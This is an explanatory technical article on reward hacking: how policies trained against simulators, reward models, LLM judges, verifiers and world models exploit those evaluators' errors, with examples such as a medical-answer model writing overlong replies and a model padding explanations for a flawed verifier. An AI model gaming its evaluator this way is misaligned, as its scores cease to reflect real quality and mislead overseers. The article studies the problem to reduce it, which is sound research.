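# Policies that exploit flaws in the models judging them during joint training

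## Policies, evaluators and the reality they stand in for

Engineers often train a system against a substitute for the thing they care about. A walking robot's controller runs in a simulator before it runs on the robot, and a language model receives scores from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. The system in training is the policy, and whatever scores it is the evaluator. The evaluator stands in for reality, which may be the physical robot, people's actual judgement of an answer, or an exact check of the task. Every evaluator is sometimes wrong, and training tends to produce exploits, which are behaviours that score well only because of the evaluator's errors. Robotics researchers have studied the problem since the 1990s as the reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance under the evaluator and its performance in reality. Researchers who train language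 models call it reward hacking or overoptimisation. Their evaluator is often a model too, and it can keep learning while the policy trains.

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a four-legged robot whose eight motors followed sine waves that depended on just two numbers. An evolutionary algorithm searched a physics simulator for the pair that carried the robot farthest in ten seconds. The best gaits from ten runs covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator. On the floor, they averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm.

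*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. The researchers trained it to answer medical questions, using another language model to award points for each checklist item an answer covered. Its score on checklists of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the two criteria clinicians had written for that case. A language model applied the clinicians' criteria, so scores on them only approximate a doctor's judgement. However, judges from two model families also preferred the original model's answers when they were given no checklist.

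### Evolving robot controllers in simulation

Evolutionary robotics designs robots by variation and selection. In the method described in the review *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a computer first generates a population of random candidates, each a code called a genotype. It translates each genotype into a controller (the field's word for a policy), lets the robot act for a while, and computes a fitness, a number that measures how well the robot did. Fitter candidates become parents. Random mutation and the mixing of parents' codes produce the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the fitness is high enough or the budget runs out. If all of this happened in a simulator, the last step is to copy the best controller to the physical robot.

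In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved small neural networks in simulation to steer a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, around obstacles (*Noise and The Reality Gap*). Each run had a population of 64 and used 1,000 fitness evaluations, each consisting of two 20-second simulated trials. A workstation of the time finished a run in about 40 minutes. The same trials on the robot would have taken eleven hours, and the study's thirty runs would have taken about two weeks of continuous driving.

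*20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) reports that fitness functions in evolutionary robotics may run millions of times, whereas the 2015 review puts the realistic number of evaluations on a physical robot at a few hundred. Physical trials can't run faster than real time, and repeated use wears out the hardware until it breaks. On a larger robot, a random early controller can also damage the machine or injure a bystander.

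In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that it was "a near certainty" that programs which worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues, who quote the warning, found it too gloomy for their own simple robot and carefully measured simulator, but it has largely proved right for more complicated machines. Better simulators have not removed the problem. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried several physics engines over the years, and all of them left a reality gap. They doubt that any simulator will ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer to real robots easy.

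### Evaluators learned from data

Real trials, each a test of a policy against reality, are also scarce for language models, because they take people's time. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's choices scores the policy's answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers picked the better summary from each pair they were shown. The researchers then fitted a reward model R to these choices, which assigns a single number to any answer, and trained the policy to produce answers with high numbers.

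The second step rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. For a prompt q and two answers a and b, it sets the probability that a person prefers a to b at

P(a preferred to b | q) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(q, b) − R(q, a)))

The probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model adjusts it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible.

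In the third step, the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common procedure samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and makes above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. The medical experiment used this procedure, sampling eight answers to each of 64 prompts at each of 300 training steps. The reward model therefore scored roughly 150,000 answers in one run, far more than a panel of doctors could read.

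Most versions of the method do not maximise the reward alone. They add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's distribution of answers moves from its starting point. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training maximises

average of R(q, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log[π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)]. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

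An LLM judge is a language model given written instructions, and it needs no fitting of this sort. The instructions are often a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important, such as concision. A verifier replaces the judge with a program, such as a set of unit tests for code or an answer checker for mathematics. Verifiers can be exact about what they check, but a checker of final answers gives no signal about how the policy arrived at them (Wang, Tian and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026).

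In robotics, the learned evaluator can also be a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, typically as a sequence of future camera images. It can therefore serve as a simulator without anyone writing one by hand. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes between using world models to train a policy on experience the model generates and using them to rank candidate actions by their predicted results. Each prediction builds on the one before, so small errors accumulate, and a long sequence can end in a success that would not have happened on the robot. For this reason, *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies inside a world model, starts some sequences partway through a task.

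### Frozen, retrained and jointly trained evaluators

A frozen evaluator does not change during policy training. All the real trials that inform it, such as sensor measurements or labellers' comparisons of answers, take place before training begins. Collecting more data beforehand helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once K exceeds about log M, further movement by the policy yields no more true reward and risks losing some. The result assumes comparison pairs chosen in advance, without knowledge of their rewards. The case where data collection responds to the policy's behaviour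 remains open.

Iterated retraining updates the reward model as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes it as a loop. The current policy produces pairs of answers, labellers compare them, the reward model trains on the new comparisons (with or without the old ones), and the policy trains again on the new reward model. The paper's experiments ran for four rounds. Retraining is meant to address the fact that policy training changes the answers, so a reward model that learned from the old policy soon has to score text unlike anything in its data. Every round needs a fresh batch of real trials, which *CARE* (2026), a paper on updating rubrics during training, calls "costly and slow".

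In simultaneous joint training, the policy and the evaluator change within the same loop. *Cooper* (2025) is one such algorithm, for questions with known answers. At each iteration, the policy produces several answers, the reward model scores them, and the policy updates. The algorithm also selects an answer that a fixed rule confirms as correct, has an assistant model write an incorrect counterpart, and trains the reward model on the pair. It can do this at every step because the rule, which is its real test of correctness, takes almost no compute to run.

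Joint training includes both iterated retraining and simultaneous updating. Both can fail in ways that training against a frozen evaluator cannot, because the evaluator's errors change while the policy searches for them. In the robotics version, experiments on the physical robot correct the simulator during the evolutionary run. According to the 2015 review, models built this way had so far worked only in simple experiments.

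### A common notation

All of these settings share one form. Let x be a behaviour, such as a gait or an answer to a given prompt. Then

E(x) = V(x) + error(x)

where V is what the behaviour is worth in reality and E is the score from the evaluator. Training maximises E, and V stays out of sight until somebody pays for a real trial. For the four-legged robot E was 1,294 mm and V was 411 mm, so the error was 883 mm on average. An error above zero is optimistic and an error below zero is pessimistic. In the medical experiment the two scores come from different criteria, so subtracting one from the other would mean little, and the evidence lies in their moving in opposite directions.

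*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the simplest case, in which the error is random noise unrelated to V. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the error for LLM judges into noise and systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers.

An error that is the same for every behaviour does no harm, because it doesn't change the ranking. For this reason, the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) endorses testing whether a world model ranks successive versions of a policy in the same order as their performance on the physical robot. Errors that differ between behaviours are dangerous because they can mislead the search. Scoring a good gait too low steers the search away from it, possibly without anyone noticing, while scoring a bad gait too high steers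 the search towards it.

Measuring V throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human labels, so many experiments substitute a gold reward, usually the score of a larger reward model that the policy never trains on. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label data for reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion. Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion. This substitute makes V easy to measure at any point, but it shows how a small model diverges from a large one, and people may diverge from both. Some evidence from human labellers shows a similar divergence. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies to different degrees against an early reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran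 opposite to the labellers' preferences.

| Setting | Policy | Evaluator | Reality | One real trial | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary robotics | Controller, often a small neural network | Physics simulator | The physical robot | A run on the robot | Robot time, wear and risk of breakage; a few hundred runs are practical |
| Robot learning in a world model | Network that turns camera images into movements | Learned world model, often with a reward model | The physical robot | A run on the robot | Robot time, supervision and resetting the scene |
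| RLHF | Language model | Reward model | People's judgement | One human comparison | Reading time; thousands of hours for the Reddit summaries |
| Training with an LLM judge | Language model | Judge with a rubric | The judgement of users or experts | An expert grades an answer | Specialist time, such as a doctor's |
| Training with a verifier | Language model writing code or mathematics | Unit tests or answer checker | Whether the work is correct | An exact check or an expert review | Almost nothing if an exact check exists, otherwise expert hours |
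| RLHF experiments with a gold reward | Language model | Smaller reward model | Gold reward, in place of people | One gold score | One pass through a larger model |

The many remedies should be judged by whether they improve results in reality, not only under the evaluator. A narrower gap between E and V is not enough to show this, because the gap also narrows when E falls and V stays the same. In the medical experiment, a stronger KL penalty restored the score on the clinicians' criteria only at the point where the policy stopped learning. Regrouping the checklist, so that related items counted only if an answer met all of them, raised that score from 26.0 in the unprotected run to 36.8. The untrained model had scored 54.1, though its answers covered far less of the checklist. A remedy therefore has to beat the starting policy as well as the unprotected one. If it uses real trials, it also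 has to beat using those trials to train the policy directly.

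## How a policy finds and uses an evaluator's errors

Training favours the behaviours that the evaluator scores highest. Each score is the behaviour's true value plus the evaluator's error, so a behaviour can score highly because it is good, because it is overrated, or both. Training reinforces the behaviour in all three cases, so exploits appear even when the training algorithm works as intended.

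### Selecting for error

Suppose an evaluator scores each candidate behaviour as its true value plus an error, and that value and error are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This evaluator is right on average. The best score among 100 candidates is then about 3.5. Because value and error vary equally, each makes up half of a high score on average, so the winner's true value is about 1.8. Among 10,000 candidates, the best score is about 5.4 and the winner's true value is about 2.7. The larger search leads the evaluator to overrate the winner by more, but it also finds a better behaviour.

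If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit with a score of 8 and a value of 0, a pool of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing one, and the winner's expected value falls only slightly, to about 1.6. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten exploits. Ordinary candidates almost never reach a score of 8, so an exploit wins nearly every time and the expected value is close to zero.

| Candidates | Score of winner, no exploits | Value of winner, no exploits | Score of winner, with exploits | Value of winner, with exploits |
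|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

When the candidates include exploits, the expected value of the highest-scoring candidate peaks at between 100 and 200 candidates and then declines, while its score keeps rising. The largest search would therefore look best to anyone who tracked only the score.

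Both halves of the example are forms of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, distinguishes the two forms. In regressional Goodhart, the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, and the standard correction is to discount high scores using Bayes' rule. In the first half of the example, that means halving every score, which gives the right expectation but leaves the same candidate on top. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual behaviours for which the correlation no longer holds. Halving the scores does not fix this, since an exploit discounted from 8 to 4 still beats an ordinary candidate discounted from 5.4 to 2.7.

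The damage from selection depends heavily on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error is normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal fades only slowly as the score rises. If the error follows a power law, under which extreme values are far more common, the correlation can turn negative. The damage also depends on whether error and value are related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which less valuable behaviours tend to have larger errors, and pushing the score up drives the expected value to zero. Many real exploits plausibly resemble this case, because a behaviour that exploits the evaluator's errors often has little value otherwise.

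A general inequality covers the milder effect. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, considered a robot controller trained in n simulators whose physical parameters, such as masses and friction, come from random draws. Let Eₙ(x) be controller x's average score in those n simulators, and let V(x) be its average over all the simulators that the draws could produce. For any controller chosen in advance, Eₙ(x) is an unbiased estimate of V(x). For the controller that training selects, it isn't:

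average over draws of [max over x of Eₙ(x)] ≥ max over x of V(x)

The inequality holds because the highest score in every draw is at least as high as the score of the truly best controller, and that controller's score averages to its true value over draws. The selected controller's true value can't exceed the best controller's, so on average its score matches or overstates its true value. Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the two sides of the inequality the simulation optimisation bias. They illustrate it with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who must choose one spring setting without knowing which planet it is and wants to fly as low as possible. If the sample of past launches happens to contain too many from Mars, the setting that looks best will suit Mars too closely.

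The expected bias shrinks or stays the same as the number of simulators increases, but this is guaranteed only when the target comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulator gets foot contact wrong in the same way, adding more of them will not reveal the mistake. Decision analysts know the same bias from choosing between investments or projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value falls short of its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased.

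Policy training finds exploits more effectively than a single choice from a fixed pool, because each round of selection changes the candidates in the next. The medical experiment described earlier sampled 512 answers at every training step. If one answer in 1,000 were an exploit, the chance of sampling at least one would be about 40% in a single step and above 99% over ten steps. An exploit that scores well above its group's average causes a large update, which makes similar answers more likely at the next step, where they cause further updates. This way, a behaviour that was rare at the start can become the policy's usual one. Evolution has the same feedback, since a high-scoring controller leaves more offspring and mutation produces variations of it.

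### Exploits in simulated robots

In noise-free simulations, Jakobi and colleagues evolved a controller that exploited a very small error in the simulator. The simulated Khepera robot drove around a square arena, 50 cm on each side, containing four cardboard cylinders, and its fitness rewarded fast, straight travel. Without noise, the robot reacted identically whenever it met the same situation. One controller evolved to turn exactly ninety degrees each time, which carried it around the room indefinitely. It was blind on one side, but this did no harm as long as the circuit repeated perfectly. The physical robot never responded in quite the same way twice, so its turns were never exactly ninety degrees. It could not settle into the circuit and hit objects on its blind side. The researchers had fitted the simulator's equations to measurements of the real sensors and motors, but these runs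 left out the robot's variability, and the controller worked only without it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of cruder exploits. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures from connected blocks, selecting them for swimming. His simulator at first used the Euler method, which advances motion in small steps, treating the rate of change as constant within each step. This worked for ordinary movements, but errors accumulated during fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

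Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem with soft robots made of cells. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the floor between steps. The simulator pushed them back up, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The team increased the damping at the floor, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

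In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Fitness depended partly on keeping mechanical stress low. Some controllers applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's memory and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score. Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. A search usually reaches the easier solution first, and in his simulator causing an overflow was easier than learning to brake an aircraft.

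Lehman and colleagues distinguish these software faults from fitness functions that measure the wrong thing. When Sims selected creatures for average speed over ground, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. The physics was sound, and a real tower would also move quickly as it fell. The fault was in what Sims chose to measure. Similarly, an LLM judge can correctly apply a rubric that leaves something out.

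Patching one exploit may expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next run violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. This anecdote comes from a collection whose editors chose 32 of 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens. Other teams, including Sims's, got realistic behaviour after a few repairs.

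The runs with the four-legged robot described earlier used no real trials during evolution. Mouret and colleagues also tried a stronger search, adding a second objective that rewarded controllers for behaving differently from the rest of the population. Such diversity objectives help evolution escape mediocre solutions. This one raised the average simulated distance from 1,294 mm to 1,379 mm, while the real distance went from 411 mm to 385 mm. The original runs varied too widely for that difference to count as a decline, but the improvement in simulation clearly did not carry over to the robot. A plot in the same paper shows that the gaits' performance on the real robot falls as evolution proceeds.

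According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues proposed the explanation that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models poorly. This goes further than the simulation optimisation bias, which arises even from harmless-looking random errors. It implies that the errors cluster in particular kinds of behaviour, which a search could in principle avoid. Koos and colleagues built a method on that idea.

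### Training against verifiers with known errors

The true reward for an individual answer from a language model is usually unavailable, so it is hard to connect an evaluator's errors to what a policy learns from them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. The task uses access gates, programs that allow or block an action by an AI agent. Each gate takes ten features of the situation as input, such as the tool, the user's role and any prior violations, with 124,416 possible combinations. A language model has to explain a gate's decision by citing the features responsible.

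Because the number of combinations is finite, a program can list every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. The true reward combines precision, the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. Explanations lose points for being too long or stating the wrong decision.

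The researchers then damaged this exact verifier in seven ways. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps and used the intact verifier to record the true reward of every answer. On 96 cases from gates not used in training, the model started at a true reward of 0.731. Training against the exact verifier raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, an average of 0.871.

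One damaged verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. Adding an irrelevant feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so the verifier could not detect padding. By the end of training, it gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true reward had fallen to 0.667. In a second run, the true reward ended at 0.639. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, and one late explanation cited eight features when three were sufficient. The explanations used fewer words even as they cited more features, so a length check would not have revealed the padding. A verifier that scored recall but not precision had a similar effect, with a final score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

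Another verifier checked only whether the answer stated the right decision. Many verifiers for mathematics and code work this way. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so almost all its answers scored 1. Its training method, like that of the medical experiment, rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average, which no answer can do when they all score 1. The model therefore received no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. Its true reward finished at 0.714, slightly below where it began.

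Random errors did more harm as they became more frequent, but the harm levelled off. The verifier misread, at random, whether the explanation cited each feature. With a 5% error rate per feature, the model finished at 0.821, close to the exact-reward runs. It finished at 0.678 with a 15% rate and 0.641 with a 30% rate. The paper describes this as dilution of the learning signal, but at the two higher rates the model ended below its starting point, and the loss at 30% was about as large as with the verifier that missed padding. The noisy verifiers' scores fell further than the true reward did, which was at least some warning.

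Errors that mostly preserved the ranking of answers did little or no harm. Training with a verifier that used an outdated gate with one rule missing produced models at 0.875 and 0.840, even though the verifier scored answers far too low. Training with a verifier that could not tell certain related features apart produced models at 0.844 and 0.806. Replacing the program that extracts the cited features with an LLM judge produced a model at 0.865 in a single run.

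### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether someone could predict these outcomes without training a model. For 60 situations, they wrote explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and scored them with each verifier. A verifier's selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting a tie as half. An exact verifier has an error of 0, and one that chooses at random has an error of 0.5.

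The verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, since good and bad explanations can state the same decision. The verifier that missed padding had an error of 0.208. The verifier with the missing rule had an error of only 0.042, even though the missing rule changed the gate's decision in about 10% of all situations. Ordinary accuracy would have been a poor guide to which verifier was dangerous.

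A second measure, the sign of the gap, shows whether the verifier is on average optimistic (a positive gap) or pessimistic (a negative one). Selection error measures how often training pushes the policy the wrong way, and the sign helps predict what happens when it does. An optimistic verifier that ranks outputs poorly rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can reach, such as padding, and the policy moves steadily towards it. A pessimistic verifier tends to withhold reward from good behaviour, which wastes training but doesn't steer the policy towards a particular bad behaviour.

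The results from the original set of runs roughly fit a simple formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps with a learning signal

Damage is the true reward lost relative to training with the exact verifier. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking caused about 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier was optimistic. The researchers fitted this formula after the runs had finished, so its close fit is weak evidence that it would predict new runs.

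They then repeated the work with different training software, two model families and several variations in set-up. The padding verifier caused some damage in all ten repetitions, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. Cited features increased every time. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm per unit of misranking, by a factor of 3.2, but the interval around that figure runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

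The damage was smaller in the repetitions, where it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, than in the original runs, where it averaged 0.218. None of the explanations tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the difference. The model's initial ability affected whether it learned the exploit. When extra preparation raised one model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage rose from 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. A weaker model may therefore appear safe with a verifier that a stronger one would exploit.

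One repetition with the decision-only verifier also weakened the case that verifiers with no learning signal merely stop the model from learning. It lost as much true reward as the run with the padding verifier, because the few remaining updates let the model drift. The experiments included no model above 4 billion parameters. When training used 14 real public access policies instead of synthetic gates, the task was too easy to reveal any damage. The audit is a promising way to reject a bad verifier using few resources, but it needs examples whose true quality is already known, and it can only find errors that those examples contain.

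### Why learned evaluators are often optimistic

In that experiment the researchers chose the verifiers' errors. A learned evaluator's errors come largely from its data, and they tend to be greatest for behaviours that the data barely cover. Even if the evaluator overrated behaviours as often as it underrated them, selection would favour the overrated ones. This problem arises with reward models as the policy's answers move away from the ones that people compared, and true reward often rises at first and then falls.

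Robot world models have a further bias toward predicting success, because their training data consist largely of successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of how reliably world models follow actions, includes a case in which the instruction described a humanoid robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean video of the robot grasping the carton and lifting it.

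*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that fits its data well can still have errors for a policy to exploit. Suppose that each starting situation in the data appears with only one sequence of actions. The model can then predict every recorded outcome from the situation alone and ignore the actions. It will have learned nothing about what other actions would have done, but a policy in training keeps trying other actions. Adding recordings of failures may not solve the problem, since the model can associate failure with the situations in those recordings and still ignore what the robot did.

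To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and ran them to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model gave 79% of 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5, the threshold for predicting success. Its average value for successful sequences was only 0.002 higher than for failing ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, it ranked the success higher 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

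The bias can also be pessimistic. On another set of tasks, the same model gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to 99.7% of successes. It was just as unable to distinguish successes from failures, though counting only overrated failures would have made it look excellent.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that world models show a related insensitivity to changes in the scene. They looked for pairs of similar conditions where a difference, such as a moved object, sharply lowered a robot policy's success rate, and ran the same policy inside seven world models. In one simulated environment, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the drop. A model that understates the drop doesn't necessarily overrate the policy, since it could predict failure in both conditions. But if it predicts success in both, training inside it doesn't push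 the policy to handle the harder one.

Xu and colleagues tried to repair the models by training them further on the altered sequences, including those that still succeeded. Across four repaired models, the share of overrated failures on the first set of tasks fell from 80% to an average of 38%. On a physical robot arm, the share was 90% for a model trained further only on successes and 33% after the repair. With the number of failures held equal, training on altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for training on failures from the policy's own attempts. A controlled change to a successful sequence isolates the action that made the difference, whereas an ordinary failure usually has no matching success.

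In the main comparison, the repair raised the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly predicted would fail from 31% to 38%. The model tested in simulation also chooses the robot's actions. The repair considerably improved this model's predictions of failure, but not its task performance. Its average task success was 96.6% after the repair, compared with 96.8% after the same amount of further training on ordinary data and 98.7% for the released version.

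## What changes when the evaluator is trained too

An exploit that works against a frozen evaluator keeps working throughout training. Joint training can remove it by refitting the evaluator on labelled samples of the policy's new behaviour. Whether this works depends largely on who labels the samples and how soon.

### One cycle of joint training

Joint training repeats the loop described earlier. As the policy trains, its outputs move away from the data the evaluator was trained on. A sample of those outputs is then labelled, and the evaluator is retrained on these labels before the policy resumes training. The labels may come from a person, a robot run, a program or another model.

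During training, the policy can find and exploit an error the evaluator already has. Refitting the evaluator can create a new error, because changing a neural network's scores for labelled outputs also changes its scores for unlabelled ones. Refitting can also bring back an old error if the labels that corrected it are no longer in the data.

An exploit survives at least until the next refit, and longer if the labelled sample misses it. In a sample of 100 outputs, an exploit that makes up 0.1% of the policy's outputs has about a 10% chance of appearing. That chance rises to 63% for an exploit that makes up 1% of outputs, and to nearly 100% for one that makes up 10%. Refits therefore tend to catch exploits only after they have become fairly common. Even when the sample includes an exploit, one label among a hundred may barely change the evaluator. If the labels are wrong about the exploit,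 more refits won't remove it.

Refitting the evaluator often leaves the policy less time to use an exploit but requires more labels, so refitting at every step is practical only when labels are easy to obtain, as in *Cooper*.

### Which side should learn faster

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the joint training of a policy and a world model as a game between two players. The policy π maximises its reward inside the learned model M̂. The model minimises its prediction error on the data that the policy collects in the real environment:

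policy: maximise J(π, M̂)

model: minimise ℓ(M̂, μ)

J is the expected total reward, μ is the distribution of situations and actions that the policy encounters in reality, and ℓ is the average prediction error over μ. The policy's reward depends on the model, whose data in turn depends on the policy.

At an equilibrium, neither player can improve much on its own. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that the policy is then close to the best possible one in reality, with a shortfall of at most a constant times

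ε_π + √ε_M / (1 − γ)² + D / (1 − γ)

Here ε_π is how far the policy falls short of the best score available inside the model, and ε_M is the model's prediction error on the policy's behaviour. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. D is the distance between the situations the best policy would encounter in reality and those it would encounter inside the model. More computation reduces ε_π and more data reduces ε_M, but data from the current policy does not necessarily reduce D.

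Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that a fast gait will make a robot fall. A policy trained in the model avoids this gait, so the robot never tries it and no data correct the prediction. If the model instead wrongly predicts that the gait will work well, the policy adopts it, and trials on the robot reveal the error. Joint training on real data therefore corrects optimistic errors more readily than pessimistic ones.

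The theorem describes a good end point but not how to reach it. One obvious method is to update the policy and the model simultaneously in small steps. Another is for each to jump to its best response to the other's current version. Large jumps are risky because a very different policy produces situations the model has no data on, and the policy can be misdirected by a model that has changed a lot.

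Rajeswaran and colleagues instead treat the policy and the model as players in a Stackelberg game, where one leads and the other follows. The leader changes slowly, and the follower adapts almost fully to each change. When the policy leads, the model fits the latest data closely, and the policy then takes a small step. When the model leads, the policy trains until it scores highly in the current model, and the model then changes gradually, in practice by training on all the data collected so far.

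The researchers compared the four methods on simulated control tasks, including reaching with a seven-joint arm and handling a pen with a robotic hand. Both leader-follower methods improved almost steadily, and the policy-as-leader version learned faster. Small simultaneous steps eventually reached a success rate of nearly 100%, but needed much more data and fluctuated during training. Simultaneous best responses never made consistent progress.

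Each of the two leader-follower methods also recovered faster from a different disturbance. When the researchers changed the forearm's length partway through training, the policy-as-leader version recovered faster because its model soon discarded the outdated data. When they moved the targets instead, the model-as-leader version recovered faster because its model was accurate for a wider range of movements.

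Either the policy or the model can therefore change quickly, provided that the other changes slowly. Both options have practical drawbacks that these experiments did not capture, because their "reality" was another simulator. If the policy is the leader, meaning the slow side, it needs new real trials after every small step. Making the model the leader requires fewer rounds, but in each round the policy fully exploits the model's current errors before the next real trial, which could break a physical robot.

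### Lag and the cost of a frozen verifier

When the policy changes faster than the evaluator, the evaluator's judgements become out of date. Freezing the evaluator is the extreme case of this lag. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from freezing while training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on mathematics problems without access to the correct answers.

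The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. If at least 60% of them agreed on an answer, that answer became the training label. If fewer than 40% agreed, the same model acted as a verifier and checked the five most common answers, and the most common one that passed became the label. If agreement fell between these thresholds, the most common answer became the label without a check. The verifier was also trained throughout, mainly on problems with strong agreement, where the most common answer was usually right.

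Freezing the verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks. On problems from AIME25, a 2025 mathematics competition, freezing it reduced the share of single answers that were correct from 18.2% to 9.8%, and the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct from 47.0% to 28.8%. The untrained model scored 7.8% and 31.6%, so training with a frozen verifier made the model worse on the second measure. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% during training because the solutions it judged had changed.

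Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *CoVerRL*, using a related method and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Averaged over four benchmarks, first-attempt accuracy was 36.9% with a learning verifier and 33.4% with a frozen one. Training on majority answers without any verifier gave 33.1%, so the frozen verifier added only 0.3 percentage points.

Lag may not explain the whole loss. In both methods a single model writes and checks solutions, so freezing the verifier also removes a training task that could improve the model's reasoning. When Pan and colleagues kept training the verifier but stopped using it to filter labels, first-attempt accuracy averaged 34.6%, still higher than with the frozen verifier.

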